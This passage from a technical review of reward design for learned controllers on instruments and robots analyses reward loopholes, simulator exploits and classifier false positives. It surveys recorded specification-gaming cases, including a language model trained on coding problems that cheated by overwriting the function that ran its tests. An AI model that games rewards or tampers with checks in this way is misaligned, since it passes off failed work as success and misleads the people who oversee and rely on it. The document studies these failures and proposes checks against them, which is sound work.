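This formula lets the controller collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose one move lowers the rate from 80% of the maximum to 20%, and the next restores it. The round trip earns 12b₀ − 2p, while climbing from nothing to 90% earns at most 18b₀ before penalties. If the step penalty p is small, two round trips earn more than the whole alignment. The circling bicycle exploited the same kind of loophole, but Gajewski and colleagues report no controller that did so. They found that too small a success bonus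 delayed completion. Repeated bonus collection would cause such a delay, but so would any weak incentive to finish.

The loophole also depends on the discount factor, which the published settings list as 0.0003. This is the same as the learning rate, so it may be a misprint. If it is correct, the controller would be optimizing almost entirely for the next reward. Climbing from 80% to 90% would earn 2b₀ immediately, while the 12b₀ for recovering from a deliberate fall would come one step later and be discounted to 0.0036b₀. With the more usual 0.99, the fall would be worthwhile.

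A designer could close the loophole by counting the multiples of s below the current rate and rewarding the change in that count. Falling below a multiple would then subtract as much reward as rising above it adds.

The size of s also determines how often noise earns a bonus. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average. If a reading at the maximum contains 1,000 photons, a bonus requires a rise of 50, and the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 45. A motionless fibre would therefore earn a bonus on about 13% of steps. With 10,000 photons per reading, it would earn one on about one step in 5,000.

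The conventional search algorithm that Gajewski and colleagues used for comparison accepts a move only if the photon count has risen by more than chance would explain. The required confidence level is 99.5% or 99.9%, depending on the direction of the move. A rise from 1,000 to 1,050 photons fails this test but could earn a bonus under the reward formula.

The rounding protects against slow drift. The simulated crystal produces few pairs below about 25 °C, so the counts rise as it warms past that temperature, even if the alignment does not improve. The settings list a step length of 31, presumably in seconds. If the counts rose by 20% of the maximum over 45 minutes, each step would add only about 0.2%, too little to earn a bonus. A rapid temperature change could still earn one, and the controller does not observe the temperature.

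A higher photon count also doesn't always mean better entanglement. Checking entanglement requires comparing measurements on both photons of many pairs, whereas a count rate can include background light and photons that have lost their partners. Gajewski and colleagues measured how quickly the controller aligned the fibres, not the quality of the entanglement. In their simulation, it approached perfect alignment in about 10 minutes, compared with 30 for the conventional algorithm. They did not test either on hardware. Their results support using the controller to recover light in a simulated fibre, but don't show that it preserves entanglement.

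### How a policy finds a classifier's mistakes

Some goals are easier to recognise in a picture than to measure. For these, a designer can train a neural network classifier on images of successes and failures and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. A false positive occurs when the classifier gives a failure a high probability of success.

A classifier's low error rate in ordinary testing gives little protection against reward hacking. Suppose the classifier mistakes one failed state in 1,000 for a success. A learner that visits 20,000 different failed states will find about 20 of these errors, and the high reward will encourage it to return to them. The trained policy could then spend most of its time in states that were rare in the test.

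Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, described this problem and addressed it with a method called VICE. The user supplies examples of success, and VICE keeps training the classifier alongside the policy, labelling the states the policy visits as failures. A false positive that the policy keeps visiting then appears often among the failures and never among the successes, so its score falls. A true success also appears among the failures once the policy can reach it, but it remains among the successes, so its score settles at one half if it is equally common in both sets.

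One experiment compared VICE with a classifier trained only once, using states from a random policy as failures. A simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. On average, it finished 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier, 0.64 metres away with VICE, and 1.61 metres away with an exact reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. VICE probably did better than the exact reward because its score rose gradually near the goal, as a dense reward does. The policy did not necessarily exploit the fixed classifier, because the robot would also have stayed near its start if the classifier had given every distant state the same score.

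Singh and colleagues then tested the approach on a real arm, using only camera images as input. They gave the classifier 80 images of success for each task. At regular intervals, the robot also showed a person the highest-scoring state since the last question and asked whether it was a success. These questions were likely to catch false positives, which have high scores. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

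| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combined method needed only 25 to 75 answers per task, out of 6,200 to 25,000 steps of experience. Only the "yes" answers added information, because VICE already treated every visited state as a failure. When the robot used questions alone, a "no" also gave the classifier a new example of failure. The improvement in mug pushing from 0% with VICE to 100% with the combined method therefore came from extra examples of success, and VICE by itself can need thousands of these. Correcting false positives doesn't fully explain the combined method's success.

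### Learned progress on real robots

More recent reward models estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that sparse rewards give no such feedback. Many of the models build on vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, so that one model can judge many tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) provides a benchmark for such models when they score a whole episode at its end.

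Models that supply the reward can overrate a failure that looks nearly finished. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with one successful and one failed attempt to fold a cloth. An attempt earned a point each time a model's estimate exceeded its previous maximum. The failed attempt earned 97% as many points as the successful one under a model called GVL, 88% under RoboMeter, 84% under RoboDopamine and 82% under VIP. A single pair of attempts can't establish how common such errors are.

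A model called RARM compares short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. It estimates the robot's progress from the position of the best match in the demonstration. If the match is too weak, the model keeps its previous estimate, so an unfamiliar failure earns no further reward. With this confidence check, the failed attempt scored 0.50 times as much as the successful one, compared with about 1.89 times as much without it.

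RARM also gives 1 point for each new maximum in its estimate and nothing for returning to an earlier level. This prevents the repeated bonuses of the satellite reward, but a large advance earns no more than a small one. If the demonstration contains 100 clips, a robot that matches them one at a time can earn 100 points, while one that moves twice as fast and skips every other clip earns 50. Without discounting, this part of the reward therefore favours slow progress. Rewarding the size of each advance would remove that incentive. The loophole follows from the formula, but no one has observed a robot exploiting it.

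The confidence check appears to help on hardware. Yang and colleagues used RARM to improve an existing robot policy and compared it with a reward given only for success. After 30 practice attempts, the robot passed an object between its two arms in 14 of 30 tests with RARM and in 5 with the success reward. With RARM, it also opened a drawer more often (19 tests versus 16) and picked up an eraser more often (17 versus 9).

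Training the reward model on failures may also help. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on both successful and failed robot attempts. Given 30 minutes to learn each task, robots succeeded in 60.0% of tests on three precise insertion tasks with this model and 37.8% with RoboMeter, the strongest of the other learned rewards tested. On three other manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0% and 81.7%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on failures.

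Another safeguard is to use the learned progress estimate as a potential, as *ProgAgent* (2026) does. False progress estimates can then slow learning but can't change the best policy, provided the base reward detects success accurately, the estimate stays fixed and the final potential is zero. This protection fails if the base reward comes from the same faulty model. *ProgAgent* also retrains its model to correct false positives from states that look familiar but the robot has not explored.

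### A classifier that only stops the run

The crystal aligner had no incentive to fool a classifier, because its training reward came from the crystal's true angle in the simulator. Oppliger and colleagues used a separately trained classifier only on the real diffractometer, where it examined each diffraction pattern and stopped the run if the crystal appeared aligned.

Oppliger and colleagues trained their classifier on 48,000 simulated patterns to recognise three kinds of symmetry axis and reject all other orientations. It was highly accurate on both simulated and real patterns, but it sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting a symmetry axis in a real pattern where there was none. Such errors usually came with a low estimated probability, so they suggest accepting a result only if its estimated probability exceeds 95%.

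A false positive here stops the run at the wrong orientation but doesn't train the policy to go there, so the policy encounters the classifier's errors only by chance. Even so, if the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of misaligned patterns and each run passed through five misaligned patterns, about 5% of runs would stop early. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk but make the classifier miss some correct alignments, and the policy might then turn the crystal away again. If an experimenter later continued training on the diffractometer with the classifier's output as the reward, training would reward the policy for finding orientations that the classifier wrongly accepts.

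### When the simulator is wrong

The exact positions and angles in a simulator are free of sensor and classifier errors, but they describe a model of the instrument. If the model contains an error, a policy can learn to exploit it and receive reward for results that the real instrument would not produce.

Tracey and colleagues split a tokamak discharge into segments to speed up training, and considered what unwanted behavior this might teach a policy. A separate program calculated the coil currents at the start of each segment from the desired plasma shape. It ignored some effects of changing currents, so its values didn't necessarily match the currents at the end of the previous segment. A policy might learn to increase the coil currents aggressively because each new segment reset them before they reached their limit. It might also learn to make large swings in current to smooth over the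 mismatch.

Suppose a coil has a limit of 100 units and a policy adds 60 during each segment. In a complete discharge, the policy would need 120 units by the end of the second segment. Training only on separate segments that each start at 0 would hide this problem, because the policy would never reach the limit.

The researchers did not observe either behaviour. They generally assigned 25% to 50% of the simulator copies to the full discharge, where the currents carry over from one segment to the next, so a policy that relied on resets would score badly there. After training a policy with three segments, they ran it on TCV itself and found no noticeable effects of the division. That was only one discharge, but it tested the specific exploit they had worried about.

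Tracey and colleagues note that the reward can also include terms that discourage a policy from entering states the simulator models poorly. These terms could stop the policy from exploiting a weakness in the simulator, but the designers have to know where the weakness is, and they may also exclude useful plasma shapes. Poorly modeled states can be hard to avoid during training because random exploration sometimes takes the simulated plasma to the limits of what is physically plausible.

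### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the settings during training so that a policy can't depend on one exact version of the simulator. On TCV, the simulator added new sensor noise at every step and changed the plasma's resistivity, pressure and one property of its magnetic field at the start of each episode. For the crystals, Oppliger and colleagues varied the detector distance from 4 to 6 centimetres and the spacing of atoms in cubic crystals from 3 to 15 ångström. They also removed a quarter of the diffraction spots and added up to 10% false ones.

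Varying the simulator's parameters during training discourages exploits that work only under particular conditions. Suppose a trick gains 10 points when the resistivity lies in one tenth of its range and loses 5 points elsewhere. Its average effect is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points, so training will tend to remove it. Training will still favour a trick that gains even one point in every version of the simulator.

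Domain randomisation trains a policy on many versions of a simulator, so it can't catch an error that all the versions share. The simulator of the TCV tokamak kept its randomly chosen plasma properties constant throughout each episode, so no policy learned to handle a change in them during a discharge. Real conditions can also lie near or beyond the edge of the training range. The plasma's resistivity may have done so when the narrow-reward policy performed poorly on TCV.

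Designers can vary only the features they think of. Oppliger and colleagues stopped the crystal policy from heading for the wrong axis by adding more cubic structures to the training mixture, but they trained on the mixture for 400,000 steps instead of 200,000.

Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it can't reveal whether the policy exploits a modelling error, because the error raises the test score too. The results for the satellite source therefore can't rule out such an exploit. Its controller trained for 12 million steps, which would take nearly 12 years on hardware at 31 seconds per step, so training on hardware was impractical. Testing the trained controller on hardware would be much quicker, since one alignment should take about 10 minutes.

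## What reward hacks have been recorded, and were dense rewards to blame?

The loopholes in the satellite, lens and crystal rewards can be derived from the published formulas, but nobody has reported a controller that exploited them. Recorded exploits are stronger evidence because in each one an optimiser found a loophole that the designer had missed. A few happened on physical machines, and many more happened in simulators and computer games.

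### A Lego robot and an evolved radio

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran the Sarsa learning algorithm on board a small robot, with differing results on two tasks. The abstract doesn't mention an exploit, but the robot later became a standard example in the list of specification-gaming cases that accompanies Krakovna and colleagues' article. According to that list, the robot could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned reward for staying on a path. It zigzagged backwards along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path around a curve.

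The reward depended on where the robot was but not on which way it was going. Suppose it earned 1 for each step on the path. A robot that went back and forth on a straight section for 100 steps would earn 100, while one that drove round the whole course in 100 steps but strayed off it for five would earn 95. A reward for distance covered along the path, with an equal loss for going backwards, would remove this incentive and be just as dense.

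The other hardware case used an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning, so it is specification gaming but not reward hacking in the strict sense. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell describe an experiment in which Layzell tried to produce an electronic oscillator with a steady 25-kilohertz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The algorithm proposed ways of connecting the transistors, built each circuit on a board of programmable switches, scored its output, and recombined the circuits that scored best.

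At first Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. This failed, because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate at all. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output "even if the signal was just noise". For signals above 60 hertz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the output amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. Below 60 hertz, the score was the amplitude alone.

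Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and rapidly changed frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance, served as an aerial.

Two features of the score made this possible. The amplitude term rewarded amplifying any signal. The measurement was short, with 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good frequency score. A longer measurement would probably have reduced the score by lowering the ratio of f_min to f_max. The shaping term was therefore partly to blame, but the experiment had produced no oscillators without it.

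Other circuits in the same series did oscillate, but only under particular conditions. One kind stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed without it. These circuits met the objective, at least while the laboratory stayed as it was, so they were fragile solutions rather than exploits.

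Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulator decides in advance which outside signals can affect the device, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. Similarly, if a stray reflection can raise an instrument's detector reading, a controller trained on the real optical table can learn this, but one trained in simulation can learn it only if the simulator includes the reflection.

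### A brick, a boat and a stationary plane

The simulated arm that flipped a brick instead of lifting it comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up a Lego brick and press it onto another. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise taught it nothing on the full task, so they added rewards for partial success:

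| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick held and moving closer to the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

When rewarded only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the full task only with the complete set of rewards, which also included some that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second.

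While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures. The first was the flip, which earned the grasping reward because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. In the second, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the third, it held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

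Only the flip clearly earned a reward without doing what that reward was meant to encourage. The arm that held on to its brick had found a local optimum. With the published values and 100 steps left, holding the brick right beside its destination earns about 50, while stacking it promptly earns nearly 100, so the best policy is to stack. But if a failed attempt earns nothing more, trying to stack is worthwhile only for an arm that succeeds at least half the time, which an arm early in training doesn't. A better learning algorithm would fix this failure, and perhaps the flip as well, since the grasping reward is only a quarter of the stacking reward.

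Popov and colleagues also trained arms without the extra rewards. They started each training episode at some point along a successful run by an already trained controller, and every arm learned the full task from the 0-or-1 reward within a million steps. This method avoids the loopholes in the partial rewards, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

Some games also reward intermediate achievements. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored 20% higher on average than human players. Circling earned more than completing the course normally could, so this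 agent, unlike Popov's arm, was not stuck at a local optimum, and more training would only have reinforced the circling.

The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer player exploited repeatable bonuses in similar ways. Other exploits depended on a fault in the simulator. In the Atari game Riverraid, researchers rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran, which let them collect the reward without flying.

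### Scientific instruments

Richtmann, Leinen, Oppliger, Tracey and their colleagues all ran learned controllers on real instruments, and none describes a reward hack there. The closest case is LIGO's mirror controller, where some policies sent extra high-frequency energy into the mirrors until Buchli and colleagues added a reward term to discourage it.

These reports are weak evidence that instrument rewards are safe, partly because there are few of them. If one project in four ended in a hack, ten independent projects would still have about a 6% chance of producing none. Published projects are also not a random sample, because a team that finds a loophole usually fixes the reward and then describes the version that worked. Popov and colleagues mention their three failures in a single sentence, which a shorter paper might have left out.

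A hack can also go unnoticed. Layzell discovered the radio only because he checked high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope. If a laboratory judges its controller by the same sensor that supplies the reward, a controller that exploits the sensor looks like a success. Many instrument policies learn only in a simulator. If such a policy exploits an error in the simulator, it may perform badly on the instrument, and the researchers may put this down to an inaccurate model without looking for a hack.

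### Does a sparse proxy rule out hacking?

In most of these cases, the agent exploited a reward for something short of the full task, but the theory gives no general support for the conclusion that sparse rewards are safer.

The proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy is hackable applies to sparse and dense proxies alike. The reason is easiest to see for controllers that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose the proxy and the true objective never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. Then one policy is best under both and another is worst under both, and the coin can mix them in any proportion.

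Suppose a third policy scores the same on the proxy as a mixture that uses the best policy 40% of the time, but the same on the true objective as a mixture that uses it 60% of the time. A 50% mixture beats the third policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true objective, so the proxy and the true objective disagree. To avoid this, each policy must match the same mixture on both, which means that both rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove the harder case, in which the controller chooses each action from the current state alone. Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

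One of their examples has a smooth, bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy, which is hackable even though it looks like a harmless simplification. In fibre coupling, for example, suppose the true objective is the average share of light that enters the fibre, and the proxy is 1 if an episode ends above 90% and 0 otherwise. One controller always ends at 85%. Another reaches 91% in half its episodes and loses the light completely in the rest. The first averages 85% of the light and scores 0 on the proxy, while the second averages 45.5% and scores 0.5. The sparse proxy therefore favours the worse controller, whereas rewarding the power itself would rank the two correctly.

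Under the conditions of the potential-based shaping theorem, adding a potential-based term to a sparse reward makes it dense without changing how it ranks policies. The dense reward can therefore be hacked in exactly the cases where the sparse one can, so density alone doesn't determine whether a reward has a loophole.

Leaving something out of a reward can be harmless if the controller has only a finite list of policies to choose from. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone can reverse it, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Most instruments have continuous settings, so a designer can't usually rely on a short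 list of policies.

### More capable agents

Whether training finds a loophole also depends on the learner. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. For each task, they varied the size of the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

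In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slightly slowing the cars around them, while agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose that 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and merging one more would slow all 21 to 28. If the last car stays parked, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so parking earns a higher proxy reward even though that car's passengers never arrive.

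The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. Results with smaller networks would therefore have given little warning. The type of flaw also seems to have mattered:

| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
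| A different quantity, or one left out | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in too small an area | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

The pattern suggests that, for instruments, what a reward measures is a bigger concern than the exact weight of each term, but nine proxies are too few for a firm rule. A photon count used as a proxy for entanglement belongs in the second row.

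Other kinds of capability had similar effects. On Riverraid, longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. An instrument designer might make equivalent upgrades by training for longer, fitting finer motors or buying a better sensor.

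Greater capability didn't always hurt, and in a 2021 workshop version of the study Pan and colleagues claimed only that it "typically" did. Larger networks flew better on Riverraid under the proxy that discouraged shooting. They survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score, the true reward. However, a few of these agents were the ones that exploited the stationary plane.

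All these results come from simulation, and Pan and colleagues did not compare dense rewards with sparse ones. The results do show why a reward that has caused no trouble so far may still contain a loophole. For example, when Richtmann and colleagues switched to an algorithm that learned in half the time, it could have found a loophole that their earlier learners had missed.

### Two studies that varied density

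A list of known exploits can't show whether dense rewards cause more hacking, because a controller that learns nothing won't find exploits either. Popov's arm neither flipped nor stacked a brick under the sparse reward. A fair comparison has to keep the task the same, change only the reward density, and report how often the controllers succeed as well as how often they exploit the reward.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) varied the reward's density, its alignment with the true objective and its complexity, each at two levels. They trained agents 15 times with each of the eight combinations in each of five simulated environments, for 600 runs in total. Dense rewards reduced the frequency of hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones. Close alignment reduced it by 31.2%, while complexity increased it by 9.4%.

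Shihab and colleagues describe the experiment in too little detail for its results to show that sparse rewards are riskier. They don't define "dense" or "sparse", and it's unclear whether the 18.7% reduction is relative or in percentage points. In a separate part of the study, experts found hacking in 21.3% of episodes. From that rate, a relative reduction would leave 17.3%, while a reduction in percentage points would leave 2.6%.

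The labels are a more serious problem. In that separate part, experts labelled 2,156 of 15,247 episodes. Automatic detectors labelled the rest, counting an episode as a hack if at least three of six detectors agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and base their accuracy figures for that part on the expert labels. They give no such explanation for the 600 runs in the density experiment. They report the detectors' accuracy there, which would require some independent labels, but don't say where those labels came from.

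If the detectors supplied the labels, reward density could have affected the measurement directly. One detector flags jumps in reward of more than three standard deviations. In a 100-step episode with a single reward of 1 for success, that reward is a jump of about ten standard deviations, even if the agent did the task perfectly. Another detector flags a weak correlation between the proxy and the true objective over 50 steps, and a sparse reward is usually constant over that period. Sparse rewards might therefore be flagged more often without producing more hacks. Requiring three detectors to agree would reduce this bias but might not remove it.

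The paper also describes the study inconsistently. The methods section lists three custom environments, but the density experiment uses five. One passage describes the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes as free of hacking, although the experts found hacking in about a fifth of them. The study is a reason to test whether reward density affects hacking, but it is not good evidence of the effect's size or even its direction.

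Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide a clearer comparison, though on a very different task, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a language model to solve programming problems in an environment where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They compared a sparse reward for passing every test with a dense reward proportional to the number of tests passed.

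Hacking became common slightly later with the dense reward, but the delay was not statistically significant. The delay came after the first hack, which the models trained on the dense reward found no later than the others. By the end of training, the difference in hacking was negligible, and the dense-reward models solved slightly more problems.

Wong and colleagues attribute this to how the training algorithm compares answers. It generates 16 answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer cheats and receives the full reward of 1. If the other 15 get 0, the cheating answer is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If partial credit spreads the others evenly from 0 to just below 1, it is only 1.6 standard deviations above, so the algorithm reinforces each cheat less. But a cheat still gets the same reward as a perfect solution, so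 training can eventually favor cheating.

A similar effect could occur on an instrument when a loophole earns the full reward whether the reward is dense or sparse. For example, a classifier might misclassify an overexposed image as a perfect alignment. Rewards for partial progress would narrow the gap between the reward for that error and the rewards for the controller's other early attempts. But an algorithm such as Q-learning doesn't compare a group of answers to the same problem, so this explanation wouldn't apply to it directly. The result for language models therefore gives little reason to expect dense rewards even to delay reward hacking on most instruments.

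The coding comparison also didn't test the type of loophole that matters most for shaped instrument rewards, which is one that the dense term adds and the sparse reward didn't have. Its partial credit came from the same tests as the full reward, and the model hacked both by overwriting those tests. On an instrument, the dense term often measures something new, such as the difference between two images or a rise in photon count, and the policy can exploit that measurement. Flipping the brick, for example, would have earned nothing under a 0-or-1 reward for stacking. Neither study measured how often dense terms add such loopholes on instruments, where readings are noisy and a progress reward may depend on an imperfect measure of distance.

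## How can designers find loopholes before the instrument runs?

The designers of the boat race, the Lego robot and the brick-stacking arm learned of each loophole only after an agent had found it. This is a bad way to find loopholes on an instrument, because training can take days and a bad policy can break equipment. Simple arithmetic on the reward formula can reveal many loopholes before training, though few designers seem to check this way.

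### Trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train a controller, and change the reward if they dislike the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

They studied the consequences in a small simulated world where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

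Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then changed one training setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. They also tested 107 functions with four algorithms. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth.

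When Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times with the functions whose results had changed most, the differences remained. This makes it less likely that the low correlations arose by chance, as they could if many of the functions performed about equally well. With one function, agents were fed for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a reward, so the learner may not account for all of this effect. Changing the learning rate can't change the best policy, but it reordered the functions almost as much.

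A reward function is overfit to an algorithm if it does better than another reward function with that algorithm and its settings, but worse across the wider range of learners people might use. A designer who adjusts the reward values until one learner succeeds may be compensating for that learner's weaknesses. The reward can then fail after a software upgrade, or make a new algorithm look worse than it is.

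The reward for fibre coupling carried some of this risk, because Richtmann and colleagues tuned it in their virtual testbed with a single algorithm, a goal of 80% and episodes of 20 actions, then used it on the optical table with goals up to 90% and episodes of 30. They avoided a related mistake by judging candidate rewards mainly on how often the controller reached the goal, since the return itself changes whenever the reward does.

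Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for the grid world in one hour. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 whose work allowed the comparison, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, kept the agent fed for at least 20,000 more steps out of a million than their final choice did. That threshold includes mild cases, but one participant discarded a function that kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031.

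In a more basic error, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps from the water, so the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, while staying put earns 0.3 on most steps. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each situation seemed, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up the rewards.

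### Checks borrowed from driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks for reward functions and apply them to published work on self-driving cars. One check is whether a reward function ranks two runs in the same order as any sensible person would. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. A laboratory can apply the same check by comparing the return for a run that improves the alignment and then breaks a part with the return for a run in which the motors never move.

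Another check concerns risk. If G is the return of a run, a reward function is indifferent between trying and staying still when the chance of success p satisfies

G(still) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(damage)

The designer can then ask whether that p is acceptable. It was not for the driving rewards. According to Knox and colleagues, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would pass under even the most cautious of the nine.

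They also advise designers to look for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, and to write down the true reward separately from any shaping. Of 19 papers they reviewed, 13 contained shaping, and none of the eight shaped rewards they examined closely was separated in this way. They consider trial and error acceptable for tuning a separate shaping term, or when a run has changed the designer's idea of what the task requires.

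The last check is whether the published description is complete. Only one of ten driving papers gave all four of the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a step. Without these, readers cannot calculate a return. In the satellite example, the discount factor alone determined whether the reward had a serious loophole.

### Scoring bad policies by hand

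The designer can combine these checks by writing down a plain success and several bad policies, calculating each return with the real discount factor and ending rules, and changing the reward if a bad policy earns a higher return than the success. After every change, the designer has to recalculate all the returns.

In an invented example, a controller tilts mirrors to send a laser beam to a detector. It can also switch the detector to high gain, which multiplies the reading by four, up to a maximum of 1. The first draft of the reward equals the reading at each step, except that a reading of at least 0.9 ends the episode with a reward of 10, and a reading below 0.05 ends it with a reward of −5. Episodes last at most 40 steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and the reading starts at 0.3. A straightforward success takes six moves, each of which raises the reading by 0.1.

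| Policy | Draft | Endings only | Endings only, reading divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success in six moves | 12.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Standing still at 0.3 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillating between 0.3 and 0.4 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hovering at 0.8 until time runs out | 25.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hovering at 0.8, then finishing on the last step | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Losing the light at once | −5 | −5 | −5 |
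| Saturating the detector at once | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the draft reward, both kinds of hovering earn more than the plain success. Standing still earns less, but only because the beam starts in a poor position. From a starting reading of 0.5, standing still would earn 16.6 and a plain success 11.8, so the designer should repeat the calculation for several starting states. Similarly, in Booth and colleagues' study, many rewards were sound in the easy layouts but wrong in the hard ones.

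The second version drops the reward for the reading and keeps only the rewards at the end of an episode. This removes the incentive to hover but creates one to saturate the detector. Switching to high gain turns a reading of 0.3 into the maximum of 1, which counts as a success on the first step and so yields slightly more reward than actually aligning the instrument. The first version hid this loophole because a controller that aligned the instrument was also rewarded for the light it collected along the way.

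Changing the bonus or penalty cannot fix a false reading, so the designer has to change the measurement. Dividing the reading by the gain turns the saturated value into 0.25, which does not count as a success. All the bad policies now earn less than a plain success. The controller still needs guidance before it first reaches the goal, which the designer can provide by adding a potential-based term that uses the corrected reading. This term lowers every figure in the last column by 0.3 and leaves their order unchanged.

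The reward may still fail the check on risk. With 10 for success, −5 for losing the light and 0 for standing still, a gamble has a higher expected reward than standing still if it succeeds more than one time in three. A designer who accepts at most one loss in 20 attempts would need a penalty of 190. With that penalty, an untrained controller that loses the light in a fifth of its episodes would lose 38 per episode on average and gain at most 8 from the rest, so it would probably learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the controller improves.

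### Looking at the runs that score highest

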